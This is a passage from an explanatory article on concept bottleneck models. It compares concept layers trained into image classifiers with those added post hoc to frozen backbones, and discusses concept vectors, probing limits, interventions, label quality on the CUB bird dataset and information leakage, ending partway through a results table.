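# Concept layers in neural networks: training them in versus adding them to a pretrained model

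## What a concept layer is and the two ways of getting one

A concept layer is a layer of a neural network in which some or all of the units represent concepts, which are properties that people can name and that an input may or may not have, such as "striped", "yellow belly" or "bone spur". An ordinary image classifier computes its answer from pixels through unnamed intermediate values. A classifier with a concept layer first scores the named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores, so a person can read them and dispute individual ones.

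Engineers can train such a layer into the network, adjusting the network's own weights until particular units track particular concepts. Or they can attach the layer to the output end of a finished network and leave that network's weights unchanged. Attaching usually takes less computing and often less labelling, but it is much less clear whether the attached layer does the same job.

### From a photograph to a species

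Nearly all of a classifier that identifies bird species in photographs, for example, is the backbone, which turns each photograph into a vector of activations called an embedding. In Inception-v3, an image network common in this research, the embedding has 2,048 activations. The output layer then computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of those activations, and the classifier predicts the species with the highest score. Reading the weights would not show what in the photograph the classifier relied on, because the activations they multiply have no names.

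A concept layer might have three units between the embedding and the output, named "black wings", "hooked beak" and "yellow belly". A concept projection maps the embedding to three scores, say 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and a task head maps those scores to a species. If *f* is the backbone, *π* the projection and *h* the task head, the whole model is *h(π(f(x)))* for a photograph *x*. The layer is a bottleneck when the head receives only the concept scores, so the photograph can affect the answer only through those three numbers. Because the scores are graded, they can also carry information about the label beyond the named concepts, a problem known as leakage. The head may then distinguish two species with the same wings, beak and belly, even though it should not be able to.

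Three concepts are too few to distinguish many species. CUB, a dataset used in many of the comparisons in this field, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and researchers commonly use 112 of its annotated attributes as concepts.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to 2009. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They put an "attribute layer" of 85 properties between image and class, and assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal to test it. The attribute detectors learn from other animals. A person then describes the new animal as a list of attributes, and the system looks for images that match. In the same year, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained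 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache" and "bangs", and a final classifier compared two faces' scores to decide whether they belonged to one person. This cut the error on a standard benchmark by about 24% compared with the previous best. They collected over 125,000 labels, each confirmed by three online workers, in a month for less than $5,000.

Neural networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon outperformed these systems, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that gave the idea its present form. Their method works on almost any network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept's label.

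They also defined two measures for judging the result: task accuracy, which is how often the final label is right, and concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts are right. Measuring concept accuracy requires true concept labels on held-out data. Even with those labels, Koh and colleagues caution that a skewed test set can inflate the concept accuracy of a model that has learned some correlate of the concept instead.

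An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the output. Suppose a model scores "hooked beak" at 0.1 for a photograph, but a birdwatcher sees that the beak is plainly hooked. She overwrites the score, the task head runs again, and the predicted species may change. The intervention changes only values inside the model. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with an arthritic knee. Swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's estimate of the swelling could still improve its grade of the arthritis.

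Interventions can also identify networks that predict concepts but don't use those predictions to determine the label. Researchers have long trained networks with two branches, one that predicts the label and another that predicts concepts as an auxiliary task. Such a network can predict "hooked beak" very accurately, but editing that prediction doesn't change the label because no path connects the two.

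Some models base their output only partly on named concepts. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, place unnamed units next to the named ones in what they also call a concept layer. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer an optional residual, a path that carries information from the embedding to the output around the named concepts. Both additions can recover accuracy when the list of concepts is too short for the task. But the unnamed units or the residual may also carry information about the beak, in which case correcting the beak score no longer corrects all the information the model has about beaks.

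### Two routes, and the ground between them

The two methods of getting a concept layer differ in whether they change the backbone's weights. A retraining-based method trains the backbone, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network that has already learned something else. Post-hoc conversion keeps the backbone frozen and adds a concept layer and a new output layer on top.

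Methods fall along a range between training concepts in and adding them to a pretrained model. At one end, a network would start from random weights and learn its concepts together with everything else. Koh and colleagues, the usual reference for training concepts in, instead fine-tuned pretrained networks, using ResNet-18 for knee x-rays and Inception-v3 for birds.

Sawada and Nakamura trained a model to choose among four driving actions ("forward", "stop" and so on) using concepts such as "traffic light is green". They froze the backbone, an object detector designed by others, and trained the layers after it with labels for 21 concepts on the driving images. This is a conversion in the sense that the backbone's weights did not change, but it needed just as much annotation per image as a network trained with Koh and colleagues' method.

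Yuksekgonul and colleagues also reduce the annotation needed. They fit only a projection, using 50 pairs of example images per concept, and a sparse linear task head, which has a penalty that favours using few concepts. The example images can come from a different dataset than the task's. *AnyBottle* (2026) assumes the least, requiring only a frozen backbone and a pool of features that another method, such as a sparse autoencoder, has found without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. A conventional classifier on the same backbone then guides which features to keep.

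So frozen weights and saved labels are separate economies, and a claim that conversion is "cheap" could refer to either.

### Concept vectors

Fitting a projection to a frozen backbone requires a way to find a concept such as "striped" among 2,048 unnamed activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, which was meant for explaining finished networks rather than rebuilding them. One runs pictures of striped things and pictures of other things through the backbone and keeps the embeddings. One then fits a linear classifier to find a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between the two groups. The concept vector for "striped" is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

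To score a new photograph, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure how far its embedding extends along each concept vector *c*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\langle f(x),\, c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

With a toy embedding of (3, 1) and a concept vector of (1, 1), the inner product is 4 and the squared length of the concept vector is 2, so the score is 4/2 = 2. The embedding's component in the concept direction is twice as long as the concept vector. The formula does not include the position of the boundary between striped and unstriped, so a score of zero does not mark that boundary. This is harmless when the task head is linear, because its constant term can compensate for the shift.

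If the task head is linear, the converted model is a linear classifier on the embedding whose weights must be combinations of the concept vectors. Its species scores are *WCf(x)* plus a constant, where *f(x)* is the embedding, the rows of *C* are the concept vectors, and *W* holds the head's weights. With three concepts, only three directions out of 2,048 can affect the scores, so accuracy will probably suffer. The restriction loosens as the number of concepts grows, and it disappears with 2,048 linearly independent vectors, regardless of what the vectors are named.

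All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, so that a flat boundary can separate examples with the concept from examples without it. Nothing guarantees this, and *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) gives a counterexample with lions, tigers, zebras and cows. A classifier with a linear output layer has to separate the four classes, but it can do so without grouping the two striped ones together. If the four clusters sit at the corners of a square with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, the classifier can distinguish all four animals, but no straight line separates the striped ones from the unstriped ones.

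Real networks seem to partly satisfy the assumption. Koh and colleagues took standard networks that had learned the same tasks without concepts, and used linear classifiers to predict the concepts from them. On birds, the average concept error was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for networks trained with a concept bottleneck. On knee x-rays, where the concepts are graded, the root mean square error was 0.68, compared with 0.53. They concluded that it helps to train with concepts if one knows in advance which ones practitioners will want.

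A subtler problem is that the method always produces a vector, even from a random set of pictures, as Kim and colleagues pointed out. They guarded against this by refitting each vector, typically 500 times, and discarding concepts whose effects were not consistent. This filters out noise, but it will not catch a vector that consistently picks up the wrong thing, such as grass instead of horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested for that failure. For each of 148 concepts, they fitted a linear classifier to the activations of a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. All 148 classifiers separated their training images perfectly, but this means little because the activations far outnumber the images. For each concept, they then trained a second classifier whose positive examples were images without the concept that the first had wrongly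 classified as containing it. On new images, these second classifiers still detected the concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two sets of vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts found in the same sort of room. Fairly high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

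### Reading a concept and using it

The linear classifiers in these experiments are examples of probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from another network's activations. Even if a probe reads "black wings" from the bird classifier almost without error, and the vector really does mean black wings, this doesn't show that the classifier uses wing colour to classify birds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the network is finished, and without using the network's own predictions. The probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the output layer may give it no weight.

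Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this happening with language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences with and without past-tense main verbs. In one typical architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead (with ordinary training data), probe accuracy for that architecture dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a basic limit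 of probing, and notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, one has to change something and see how the output responds. Kim and colleagues moved the activations slightly along the concept vector, calculated whether the score for "zebra" rose, and measured the share of zebra pictures for which it did. Koh and colleagues found this way of working on finished networks unsatisfactory because it is unclear how to alter the activations so that one concept changes and the rest stay the same.

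Post-hoc conversion avoids part of the difficulty. If there is no residual, the new task head receives only the concept scores, so the converted model's output depends on them, and anyone can overwrite a score. The conversion does not show whether the original classifier used wing colour, because it discards that classifier's output layer. The converted model's dependence on a score called "black wings" is also of little use if the score actually tracks dark backgrounds.

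### Four questions for any method

Comparing a concept layer trained into a model with one added to a pretrained model requires answering four questions, and a good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others.

- **What was trained?** The whole network, some of its layers, or only a projection and a task head.
- **What labels were needed?** People may have annotated the task's own images or some other collection. Many recent methods use surrogate labels, which another model produces instead of people.
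- **What accuracy changed?** The fair comparison is with the same backbone and an ordinary output layer. A drop may simply mean that the concept list was too short.
- **Are the concepts correct, and do they govern the output?** These can come apart, as the two-branch network shows with its accurate and idle concepts. For the correctness of a conversion, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask for a faithful projection, one whose scores match the true concepts on the data of the task itself. Task accuracy cannot settle either half of the question. For the second half one needs interventions, and a check on how much reaches the output by other paths.

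## Concept bottleneck models trained on knee x-rays and birds (2020)

Koh and colleagues trained concept layers into two networks, one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays and one that identifies bird species. Each concept layer has one unit per concept. In the x-ray model, a ResNet-18 feeds 10 units, and a small three-layer network turns their values into a grade. In the bird model, Inception-v3 feeds 112 units, and a single linear layer turns their values into scores for 200 species. Training changed all of Inception-v3's weights, but only those in the last 12 convolutional layers of the ResNet-18.

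### Three ways to train the layer

The backbone and projection together produce the concept scores *g(x)*, and *h* is the task head. The true concepts are *c* and the label is *y*. *L<sub>C</sub>* measures the error in the concepts, summed over all *k* of them, and *L<sub>Y</sub>* the error in the label.

Independent training fits the two halves of the model separately. The head learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use:

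$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat h = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(c_i), y_i)$$

Sequential training fits the concept predictor in the same way, but then fits the head to the predictor's outputs:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(\hat g(x_i)), y_i)$$

Joint training fits both halves at once, so errors in the label can also change the concept scores:

$$\hat g, \hat h = \arg\min_{g,h} \sum_i \big[\, L_Y(h(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \,\big]$$

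The weight λ controls how strongly training favors accurate concepts over accurate labels. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is the standard model, which still has *k* units in that layer but doesn't train them to match the named concepts. As λ approaches infinity, the concept loss alone determines *g* and the head is trained on the resulting scores, as in sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

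The difference between independent and sequential training matters most when someone corrects a score. Suppose the concept predictor usually gives hooked beaks a score of only 0.6. A sequentially trained head learns to treat 0.6 as "hooked". An independently trained head has learned from ones and zeros, so it may handle 0.6 badly, but when a birdwatcher changes the score to 1, it receives a value it was trained on.

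### Where the concept labels came from

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, and each point is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. Radiologists also scored 18 clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, on ordinal scales. Koh and colleagues used 10 of these signs as concepts. They dropped the other eight, which were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because the network had too few positive examples to learn them and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

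If a person never reached the usual threshold for arthritis in either knee, radiologists scored only the joint space, and the researchers filled in the other signs with zeros. Those zeros reflect the absence of arthritis rather than a radiologist's judgement about signs such as bone spurs, which ties the concepts to the grade more closely than anatomy alone would. The zeros also made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to distinguish using the concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged them, leaving four grades from 0 to 3.

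Crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds had labeled the CUB photographs for 312 yes-or-no attributes, with one worker per photograph. The labels were noisy, since one worker would call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which left 112. All photographs of a species therefore have the same concept labels, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different ones.

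### What the majority vote hides

The vote removes annotators' mistakes, but it also removes real differences between photographs. A branch may hide the bird's legs, and males, females and young birds of the same species can look quite different. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species lists agreed with the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when the comparison was limited to annotations that the workers had marked as definite. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker had recorded an attribute that the species list marked as absent.

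The concept predictions of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models matched the species lists about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get well above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This is a little too strong, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' errors, which a careful observer would not repeat. But a model that recognised the species and looked up its list would score 100% without checking the photograph for each attribute, and concept accuracy can't be used to detect this.

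Saralajew and colleagues investigated where such scores come from by building a network in which each concept score depends on one 33-by-33-pixel patch of the image. When they trained it on the species lists, the patch for a head concept lay near the head 80% of the time, but the patch for a body concept lay near the body only 18% of the time. The network mostly scored body concepts from patches near the head, which is the best guide to the species. Training on the original annotations instead changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Koh and colleagues' Inception-v3 takes in the whole image at once, so it has even more opportunity to use the wrong part of the bird.

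The vote also inflates task accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the original annotations alone, with no image, and the best was 37.5% accurate. They treat this as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling, since the annotations are noisy and a photograph shows differences of degree that a yes-or-no label cannot record. Their joint bottleneck, built on a ResNet-18, reached 72.6% task accuracy when trained with the species lists and 58.2% with the original annotations.

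These models do worst on birds that differ from the rest of their species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the black tern, whose underparts are black in most CUB photographs and white in a few. A model trained on the species lists tends to identify a white-bellied black tern correctly only if it gets the colour of the belly wrong. Shin and colleagues point out that the same mechanism would be much more troubling if the concepts included race or gender.

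### How much accuracy the bottleneck cost

The table gives Koh and colleagues' results on held-out data. X-ray errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), measured in grades for the task and in standard deviations for the concepts. Bird errors are the share of wrong answers. The standard model was not trained on concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes fitted afterwards. The multitask model predicts the concepts on a side branch that is not used to predict the label.

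| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On x-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models were more accurate than the standard one, but only by about a fortieth of a grade, which would hardly matter to a patient. On birds, the independent and sequential models had error rates about 6.5 percentage points higher than the standard model's. Joint training reduced the gap to 2.4 points, at least partly because it allows leakage.

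The multitask model is arguably the fairer comparison, because it was trained with the same concept labels as the bottlenecks. On x-rays it did almost as well as the joint model, which suggests that most of the improvement over the standard model came from the extra labels. On birds it did best, so the concept labels helped there too, but forcing everything through the concepts made even the joint model 3.7 points worse than the multitask model.

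Why did the cost appear only on birds? Koh and colleagues offer a partial answer in the form of a simplified linear model, in which the input has *d* dimensions, the *k* concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With σ<sub>C</sub>² for the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ<sub>Y</sub>² for that in the label, they show that with unlimited training data

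$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

Excess error is the error above that of the best possible predictor. Concepts help reduce it when they are few and less noisy than the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, a label variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.99/1.1, or 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the two variances are swapped, the bound is about 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears.

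But the bound never exceeds 1 when there are no more concepts than input dimensions, so it cannot explain why a bottleneck model would do worse than a standard one. It is based on the assumption that the input affects the label only through the concepts. This is nearly true for the x-rays, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The 112 bird attributes, however, leave out details of posture, proportions and plumage that help identify the species, and the standard model can use those details.

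Each species has its own list of concepts, so a perfect concept predictor would still identify every bird. But the head is sensitive to mistakes. An error rate of 3.4% over 112 concepts means almost four wrong concepts per photograph on average, and Shin and colleagues found that even one wrong concept raised the task error by 25%.

### Comparison with probes on a finished network

Linear probes on the standard model predicted concepts clearly less accurately than the bottlenecks did, as the table shows. For x-rays, Koh and colleagues fitted probes at every block of the network and reported the best result, an average correlation of 0.72 between predicted and true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the bottlenecks. For birds, they probed only the last fully connected layer. The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, was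 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottlenecks. They also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns features meant to be interpretable without using concept labels. Its concept error on x-rays was 0.676, almost the same as the standard model's.

The x-ray result is good evidence for training the concepts in, because each knee had its own labels. The bird result is harder to interpret because birds of the same species shared the same labels. The standard model named the right species 82.5% of the time, so one could have looked up the concept list for each species it predicted. If every wrong prediction got half of the 112 attributes wrong, the average concept error would be 0.175 × 0.5, or about 0.088, which is lower than the probe's 0.093. That assumption is pessimistic, because models tend to confuse similar birds. The network therefore had the information needed to predict the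 labels better than the probe did, and the probe's error depends on the limits of linear probes as well as on what the network learned.

### Correcting the concepts

To simulate a radiologist working with the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones, in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting two of the 10 concepts lowered the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model improved the most, from slightly worse than the others before any corrections to the best once all 10 concepts were replaced. One would expect this, since its head was trained on true concepts.

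Corrections can also increase a model's error, as they did slightly when Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1 and replaced its concept scores with the true values. When they used a linear head instead of the three-layer one, task and concept accuracy stayed about the same but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. So a model's accuracy on concepts and labels doesn't reliably predict how much corrections will help.

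On birds, the heads of the sequential and joint models take raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no particular number means "yes". To mark a concept as present, Koh and colleagues set its unit to the 95th percentile of its training scores, and to mark it as absent, they used the 5th. They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour units. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several such answers, and the independent model again gained most. Giving the joint model's head probabilities instead of raw scores made corrections work better, but raised the error before correction from 0.199 to 0.224.

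On CUB, Shin and colleagues confirmed the advantage of independent training. They also used 22 concepts from SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease, but there correcting concepts in the sequential and joint models increased the error.

They also found that halving the task error took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen in random order, as in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) choose which concepts to ask about separately for each image, based on both how uncertain the model is about a concept and how much the answer is expected to change the prediction. With five questions per image, this improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on CUB, knee x-rays and chest x-rays.

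The bird results are optimistic because the simulated birdwatcher reads her answers off the species list, so answering every question in effect tells the model the species. Asking better questions does not fix this. Shin and colleagues found that correcting all the concepts brought the error on CUB to zero. When they trained without the majority vote, correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error at all.

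The way Koh and colleagues handle hidden body parts also causes errors. They set the concepts for these parts to 0, so a black tern whose wings are out of view is labeled as not having black wings. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

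### Smaller training sets and shuffled backgrounds

Concept labels can partly make up for having fewer training images. On x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the data did as well as the standard model trained on all of it. The benefit was small on birds, where the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard model when data was scarce. The joint and standard models both beat the independent and sequential models on birds at every training set size.

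Koh and colleagues also tested whether bottleneck models rely less on irrelevant features of the image. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grass instead. The standard model's error was 0.627, compared with 0.482 for the joint and independent models and 0.496 for the sequential one.

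This is probably because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, while each species appears against only one. The bottleneck models still got almost half the birds wrong, and their concept error roughly doubled, to about 0.07. Koh and colleagues deliberately made this shift severe, and they do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to protect against an arbitrary shift.

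### The cost of labels, and of leaving concepts out

All three training schemes need a value for every concept on every training image, but none when the model is in use. From the times recorded in CUB, Shin and colleagues estimate that annotating one concept takes about 0.7 seconds, so annotating 112 concepts on 11,788 photographs would take about 257 hours. After the majority vote, however, the labels form a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, and someone with a good field guide could fill in its 22,400 entries without looking at the photographs. That is much less work, but it is only possible where the class label determines the concepts, and it has all the problems of the species lists.

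That shortcut isn't available for knee x-rays, and radiologists cost more than crowdworkers. Koh and colleagues argue that the expense may still be worthwhile, because a doctor looking at an x-ray can add a few scores with little extra work, while obtaining a new x-ray may mean another procedure for a patient. Needing three quarters less data supports this argument for a task with a short, well-established list of signs. The developers have to settle on the list before annotation starts. Adding an eleventh concept later would mean annotating every x-ray for it and retraining the model, whereas methods that convert a frozen network can add a new concept from a small set of examples.

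For many tasks, nobody can write a complete list of concepts. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which predicts how long machines will last before they fail, calls a set of concepts complete if it is enough to predict the target accurately. Engineers in industry do not know all the ways a machine can degrade, and they have labels for even fewer. Shin and colleagues measured how missing concepts affect a bottleneck model by hiding some of the concepts in synthetic data. When they hid half, the error stayed at about 13% even after they corrected all the others, compared with zero when none were hidden.

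In the experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), missing concepts reduced task accuracy at high λ but had little effect at low λ, because leakage supplied information that the named concepts did not. A joint model that is as accurate as the standard one may therefore have a good list of concepts, or a bad list and scores that no longer measure the concepts they are named after. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had already questioned whether bottlenecks with incomplete concept sets are interpretable at all. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that incomplete lists are the norm in practice, and that some leakage is often necessary for a model to be accurate and still respond to corrections.

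Koh and colleagues suggested adding a residual in such cases, although it can interfere with corrections. The machine-failure study found that models with extra unnamed units stayed accurate with a very incomplete concept set. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) rejects these additions because they make part of the prediction depend on something a person can't read. It instead uses an ordinary network as a teacher for the task head. This may help the head use the concept scores better, but it can't restore information the scores lack.

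More capacity also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a missing concept well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses images of invented robots, so the experimenters know exactly which concept is missing, the shape of the feet. It tests a concept embedding model, among others, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score and so has room for extra information. The model encoded the foot shape but made little use of it. A probe fitted to its vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy, while a probe fitted on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

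## Information leakage in trained bottlenecks

Leakage occurs when graded concept scores reveal more about the label than the concepts themselves do, and even tiny differences between scores can cause it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts cannot separate them. Suppose the concept predictor gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. Every score is correct when rounded, so concept accuracy is perfect, yet a head that compares the two scores can distinguish every cat from every dog.

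Joint training directly rewards leakage. Small shifts in the concept scores greatly reduce the label loss while barely increasing the concept loss, especially when the concept loss has a low weight. But leakage also occurs when the concept predictor never receives the labels.

### A worked example with three concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Each data point has two numerical features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points per concept. About 60% of the points have a positive label. The boundary between positive and negative points cuts across the concepts, so knowing a point's concept helps to predict its label but does not settle it. The researchers trained small networks to predict the label from different inputs:

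| Input to the network that predicts the label | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concept scores | 95.9% |
| Predicted concept scores, squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| The two features themselves | 99.3% |

The network trained on true concepts received only three different inputs, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so it could do no better than give each concept its more common label, which was right 74.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a concept predictor on the features alone. Its score was highest for the correct concept on 87.0% of points. They then froze this predictor and trained a head on its three scores, as in sequential training, and the head reached 95.9% accuracy.

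If the scores had carried only the concepts, the head should have done no better than about 74.5%. The other 21 percentage points came from the exact sizes of the scores. A point deep inside a concept's region gets a different score from one near the edge, so the scores record where the point lies. Because every point has exactly one concept, any two scores fix the third, and the scores fall on a plane, which can hold all of the original two-dimensional data. In a plot of the scores, the data and the label boundary were only mildly distorted. The head was therefore solving almost the same problem as a network that received the features directly.

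The 95.9% and 99.3% figures alone would probably lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the three concepts explain the label almost completely. Training a head on the true concepts exposes this error, and anyone with concept labels can do it easily. The accuracy on predicted scores also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. Putting the scores through a sigmoid function, which squeezes them between 0 and 1, lowered accuracy by more than six points.

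Information can leak easily through a bottleneck with more units than the input has dimensions, but Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. They removed every 4 and 5, trained a predictor for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a head to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the head should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

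### Spare units and concept whitening

Leakage grows when a concept is missing from the list. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label is positive when at least two of three independent concepts are true, but a jointly trained bottleneck has units for only two of them. Predicting the label from the true values of those two would be at most 75% accurate. The two agree half the time, which determines the label, and otherwise the label depends on the missing concept. The bottleneck's accuracy exceeded 90%, except when the concept loss had a high weight.

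Each of the two named units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a spare unnamed unit, as Sawada and Nakamura do, did not fix this. The spare unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named units still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7. Even when all three concepts had their own units, each unit predicted the other two concepts somewhat better than chance.

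Concept whitening removes the correlations between a layer's dimensions and rotates the layer so that each named concept lies along one of them. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". A small network that received the output of any single dimension could then detect any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. Uncorrelated dimensions can still depend on each other. Each dimension in this kind of network is also a grid of activations, which the usual checks reduce to one number.

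That result probably overstates the leakage in the tested network, because the final layer receives only one averaged number per dimension and so cannot use most of the information in the grid. Even so, the final layer's weights were misleading, with 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally to the task.

### Two leakage scores

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues define one score for leakage about the label and another for leakage about other concepts. Both rest on mutual information, written *I(A; B)*, which is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* the model's representation of it, and *Y* the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the conditions for the two kinds of leakage as

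$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \quad \text{(concepts-task)}, \qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \quad \text{(interconcept)}$$

In the experiment without 4s and 5s, the true value of "is a 4" never varies, so it provides no information about whether a digit is odd, and any information the score contains about oddness is concepts-task leakage. The comparison with the true concept matters most for interconcept leakage. Birds with hooked beaks often have talons, so a perfect beak score would also predict talons fairly well, and only information about talons beyond what that perfect score would provide counts as leakage.

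Because concept scores are continuous, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Parisini and colleagues report that their two scores strongly predict how models behave under intervention, and do so better than earlier measures. Their experiments with missing concepts suggest that leakage has two causes that act together. Leakage is useful to the model when the concept list is incomplete, and the training penalty for it is small when the concept loss has a low weight.

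### Rounding the scores and separating the training

The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck, whose head accepts only zeros and ones. In the version Havasi and colleagues describe, the model draws a yes or no for each concept according to its predicted probability, applies the head, and averages the head's outputs over many draws. Because the head is trained on true concepts, it cannot learn to use information hidden in the exact values of the predicted probabilities.

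Independent training removes that chance even when the head receives graded scores once the model is in use. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that researchers have recommended combining independent training with hard concepts, but that this lowers accuracy because the two halves of the model can't exchange information during training.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, give task accuracies on CUB that show the price of each remedy:

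| | Joint training | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
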